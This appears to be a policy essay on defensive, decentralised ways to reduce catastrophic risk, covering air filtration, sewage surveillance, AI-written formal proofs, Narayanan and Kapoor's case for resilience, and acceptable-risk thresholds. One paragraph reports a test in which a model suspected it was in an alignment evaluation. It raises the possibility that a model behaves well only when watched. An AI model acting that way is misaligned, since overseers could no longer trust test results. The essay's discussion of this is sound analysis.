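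Air filters are a good example of how to reduce catastrophic risk without central control. In a room with well-mixed air, the concentration of airborne virus settles in proportion to the rate at which patients breathe it out, divided by the rate at which it is removed. Suppose ventilation replaces the air twice an hour and filters clean it another four times. Together they remove virus three times as fast as ventilation alone, so the concentration falls to a third. If each patient would have infected 2.5 people in such rooms, and infections fall in proportion to the concentration, each now infects about 0.8 and the outbreak dies out.

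Stopping a disease as contagious as measles would require cutting transmission by more than 90 per cent, and air filters do much less for people who talk face to face. But filters remove particles without anyone having to identify them, so they also work against undiscovered airborne germs. They therefore provide limited general protection without surveillance, and anyone who seized control of them could do little with them except switch them off.

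Laboratories can also detect unknown germs by reading the genetic material in a city's sewage and looking for any sequence that keeps becoming more common. If cases double every four days, a warning twelve days earlier means facing an eighth as many cases. Sewage mixes the waste of thousands of people, so the test can point to a district without identifying a patient. This resembles structured transparency, except that privacy comes from the mixing rather than from cryptography. But the warning is useless if the health service has no tests, masks or vaccines to send.

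Software defences have improved quickly. Programmers usually test a program on some of its possible inputs, so they can miss dangerous flaws. In formal verification, they write a mathematical proof that the program has a certain property for every input within stated limits, and a computer checks each step. This used to be too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

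In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had written machine-checked security proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* describes proofs that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. In some cases Claude first had to repair the code. People can rerun the checking program instead of trusting Claude or Anthropic to have reasoned correctly, which fits Buterin's preference for defences without a central authority. They still need to read what the proof covers, because a program that never crashes may reveal one user's password to another.

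### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should rely on defences of this sort. They recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, and reject "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI.

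Their argument begins with the fact that an AI model often lacks the information needed to identify a harmful request. A persuasive email may be part of a fraud or an advertising campaign, and only the sender knows which. Developers who train the model to refuse such requests will frustrate honest users, while criminals can divide the work into innocent-looking tasks. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message.

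Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restriction creates single points of failure. If governments allow only a few models, thousands of products will depend on them and share their flaws. Similarly, computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows. A society that relied on restriction would be badly prepared if someone stole a model or found a cheaper way to build one. The few companies with permission would also gain power over everyone else.

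They would therefore spend money on early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, technical expertise in government and the health of democratic institutions, all of which are useful whatever AI turns out to be. More controversially, they would promote competition and open models that anyone can download. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

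The journalist Derek Thompson objected that AI's unpredictable abilities justify extraordinary regulation, including bans on selling dangerous products. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on a harm that has not yet occurred, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They want supporters of extraordinary interventions to specify in advance where they would stop. Otherwise, they argue, each more capable model will lead to demands for further powers.

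DNA screening has all three of these features to some degree. It anticipates an attack, restricts innocent researchers, and in the United States rests on an executive order. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better screening. This is consistent because they treat how extraordinary a measure is as a matter of degree, and screening restricts people very little. But it also means that their three criteria cannot settle a case without a judgment about how much liberty is at stake.

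They also explain why governments have neglected resilience. Building it requires many agencies to cooperate and legislatures to fund the work, whereas a president can restrict a company with a single order. NIST's uncertain funding is an example of this difficulty. A resilient society still needs a competent government, even if it may need little coercion.

### Who gains more from better tools?

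The case for resilience depends on the offence-defence balance, or whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. One rough measure is how much defenders must spend to cancel the effect of each extra dollar attackers spend. The balance differs between weapons and can change as a technology improves.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently, each with the same chance *p* of finding any one. On average, attackers will find 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) flaws that defenders miss. That is 9 flaws if *p* is 10 per cent, 25 if it is 50 per cent, and about 1 if it is 99 per cent. If both sides' tools improve equally, the program therefore becomes less safe at first and much safer later. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) discusses this kind of reversal.

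In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected automated searches for flaws to favour defenders, who can examine and repair their own systems before anyone attacks. Fuzzers, which feed software large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, were a good precedent. Anyone could download them, and they became a standard part of defence. In their reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor were more cautious, accepting that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk, and that restricting access might help in the short run.

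An incident that October supported both their optimism and their caution. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, issued emergency repairs for two critical flaws that researchers had reported after audits with AI models. Word leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the repairs came out, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on decoy servers but no mass exploitation. Large organizations could react within hours, but small ones with old websites, such as a village school, may never install the repairs.

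Cryptography is a harder test of whether risk can be reduced without central control. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. The companies told the American government first and are withholding the details. They say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected. Both plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027.

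Defenders have time to switch partly because the companies restricted access to their models and methods, so Narayanan and Kapoor's concession about the short run was important. But the best models that anyone can download are only months behind the leading public ones, and restriction will not protect people who never switch. Restriction has also left two companies and a few governments knowing more about these weaknesses than the people who rely on the affected systems, which is the concentration of power that Narayanan and Kapoor feared.

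Narayanan and Kapoor's view of unsafe AI is harder to defend. They argued in 2025 that a system with dangerous tendencies would fail low-stakes tests long before anyone gave it an important job. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a test in which an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 per cent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A system that suspects it is being tested may behave well only during the test. Narayanan and Kapoor had treated deception as an engineering problem that developers could solve partly by examining a model's internal workings. They may still be right, but good test results are now weaker evidence of safety than they assumed.

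### Where attack is easier than defence

Critics of limited measures may accept that all of them are worth having and still consider them inadequate. Screeners look for genetic sequences that resemble known dangers, so they can miss unfamiliar ones. Air filters stop only what travels through the air. Formal proofs protect only the programs that have them, and an attacker will look for a program that doesn't. An attacker who can kill billions needs to find only one weak point that defenders have failed to cover.

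Some weapons may have no affordable defence. After eighty years, nobody has built a reliable shield against a large nuclear attack, partly because an attacker can add warheads and decoys more cheaply than a defender can add interceptors. Bostrom suggests that protection against nuclear weapons may be impossible. If cheap weapons with no affordable defence appeared, people could not develop the defence first, and recovering well from the destruction of one city would not prevent the destruction of the next.

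The narrow points may also disappear. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) warns that the technical barriers to making harmful biological agents are falling faster than regulators can respond. Countries also apply the controls unevenly. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* distinguishes countries with formal rules, those with only guidance or fragmented oversight, and those with neither.

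Superintelligence would be harder to prepare for than a plague, because it could plan better than its opponents and look for whatever they had left unprotected. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are more right than wrong about jobs but ask the wrong question, since AI might change human life more than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor regard a catastrophe from misaligned AI as speculative. If they are wrong, nobody could recall the open models they favour.

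This objection is a strong reason to control a few technologies tightly, as governments already control plutonium. It is a weaker argument for watching everyone, because limited measures leave less danger for total surveillance to remove. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, and that screening, filters and better software would cut it to 2 per cent. Even a perfect surveillance state could then remove only the remaining 2 percentage points. If permanent tyranny is half as bad as extinction, and we ignore ordinary costs, the surveillance state is worth having only if it raises the risk of tyranny by less than 4 percentage points. Without the limited measures, the threshold would be 20 points.

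These figures are invented, and the limited measures might achieve much less. Supporters of these measures must show that the remaining risk is small, which is hard to do for threats nobody has imagined. But those who want drastic powers should compare those powers with the best combination of limited measures.

### How much risk may remain, and who decides?

Free societies already accept some preventable deaths. A speed limit of 10 kilometres an hour could nearly eliminate fatal car crashes, but hardly anyone wants to live with one. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set out rough limits for acceptable risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The regulator normally considers an activity intolerable if it exposes a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between those limits, whoever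 creates the risk must reduce it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century comes to about 1 in 550 a year. If the catastrophe were extinction, each person's annual risk of dying from it would be about 18 times the British limit. A risk of 1 in 1,000 per century would fall in the middle range, and 1 in 10,000 per century would meet the lower limit. By this standard, governments should do far more than they do now, but they need not aim for zero risk.

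There are good reasons to set a stricter standard for extinction. Nobody would be left to learn from the mistake, and the victims would include children who never agreed to the risk. Those who accept a small remaining risk can answer that unlimited surveillance would also be imposed on people who never agreed to it, including later generations. Each further cut in the risk tends to require more intrusion for less benefit, and when the target is near zero, nobody could confirm that the last cuts had worked.

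Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that people with very different views can accept, because estimates of AI risk vary enormously and rest on personal judgment. Mandatory DNA screening has drawn this kind of support. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that biologists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials signed an open letter calling for it in June 2026.

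Yet a company that builds a dangerous system also acts on a controversial belief, that the system is safe enough, and imposes the consequences on people who reasonably disagree. If the state cannot intervene until everyone agrees, the most confident company decides how much risk the rest of the world will bear. So the principle cannot always favour leaving people alone. It is more useful for choosing between restrictions, since a legislature can more easily justify a narrow rule, with published evidence and an expiry date, than a standing power to forbid anything officials consider dangerous.

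Even Buterin would keep a central control in reserve. *d/acc: one year later* (2025) describes industrial AI chips that would run only if several international bodies renewed their permission every week. In an emergency, the bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The permission would cover every chip or none, so they could not shut down only a rival's chips. But people would still have to trust a handful of organizations to recognize the emergency and to end the pause.

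No legislature represents everyone a catastrophe could kill. When a large country acts alone, its rules often affect people who had no vote on them. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and that a rule for the whole American market could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders, because foreign suppliers would comply to keep their American customers. A supplier in Kenya might have to follow standards that no Kenyan had approved, though it could refuse and sell elsewhere.
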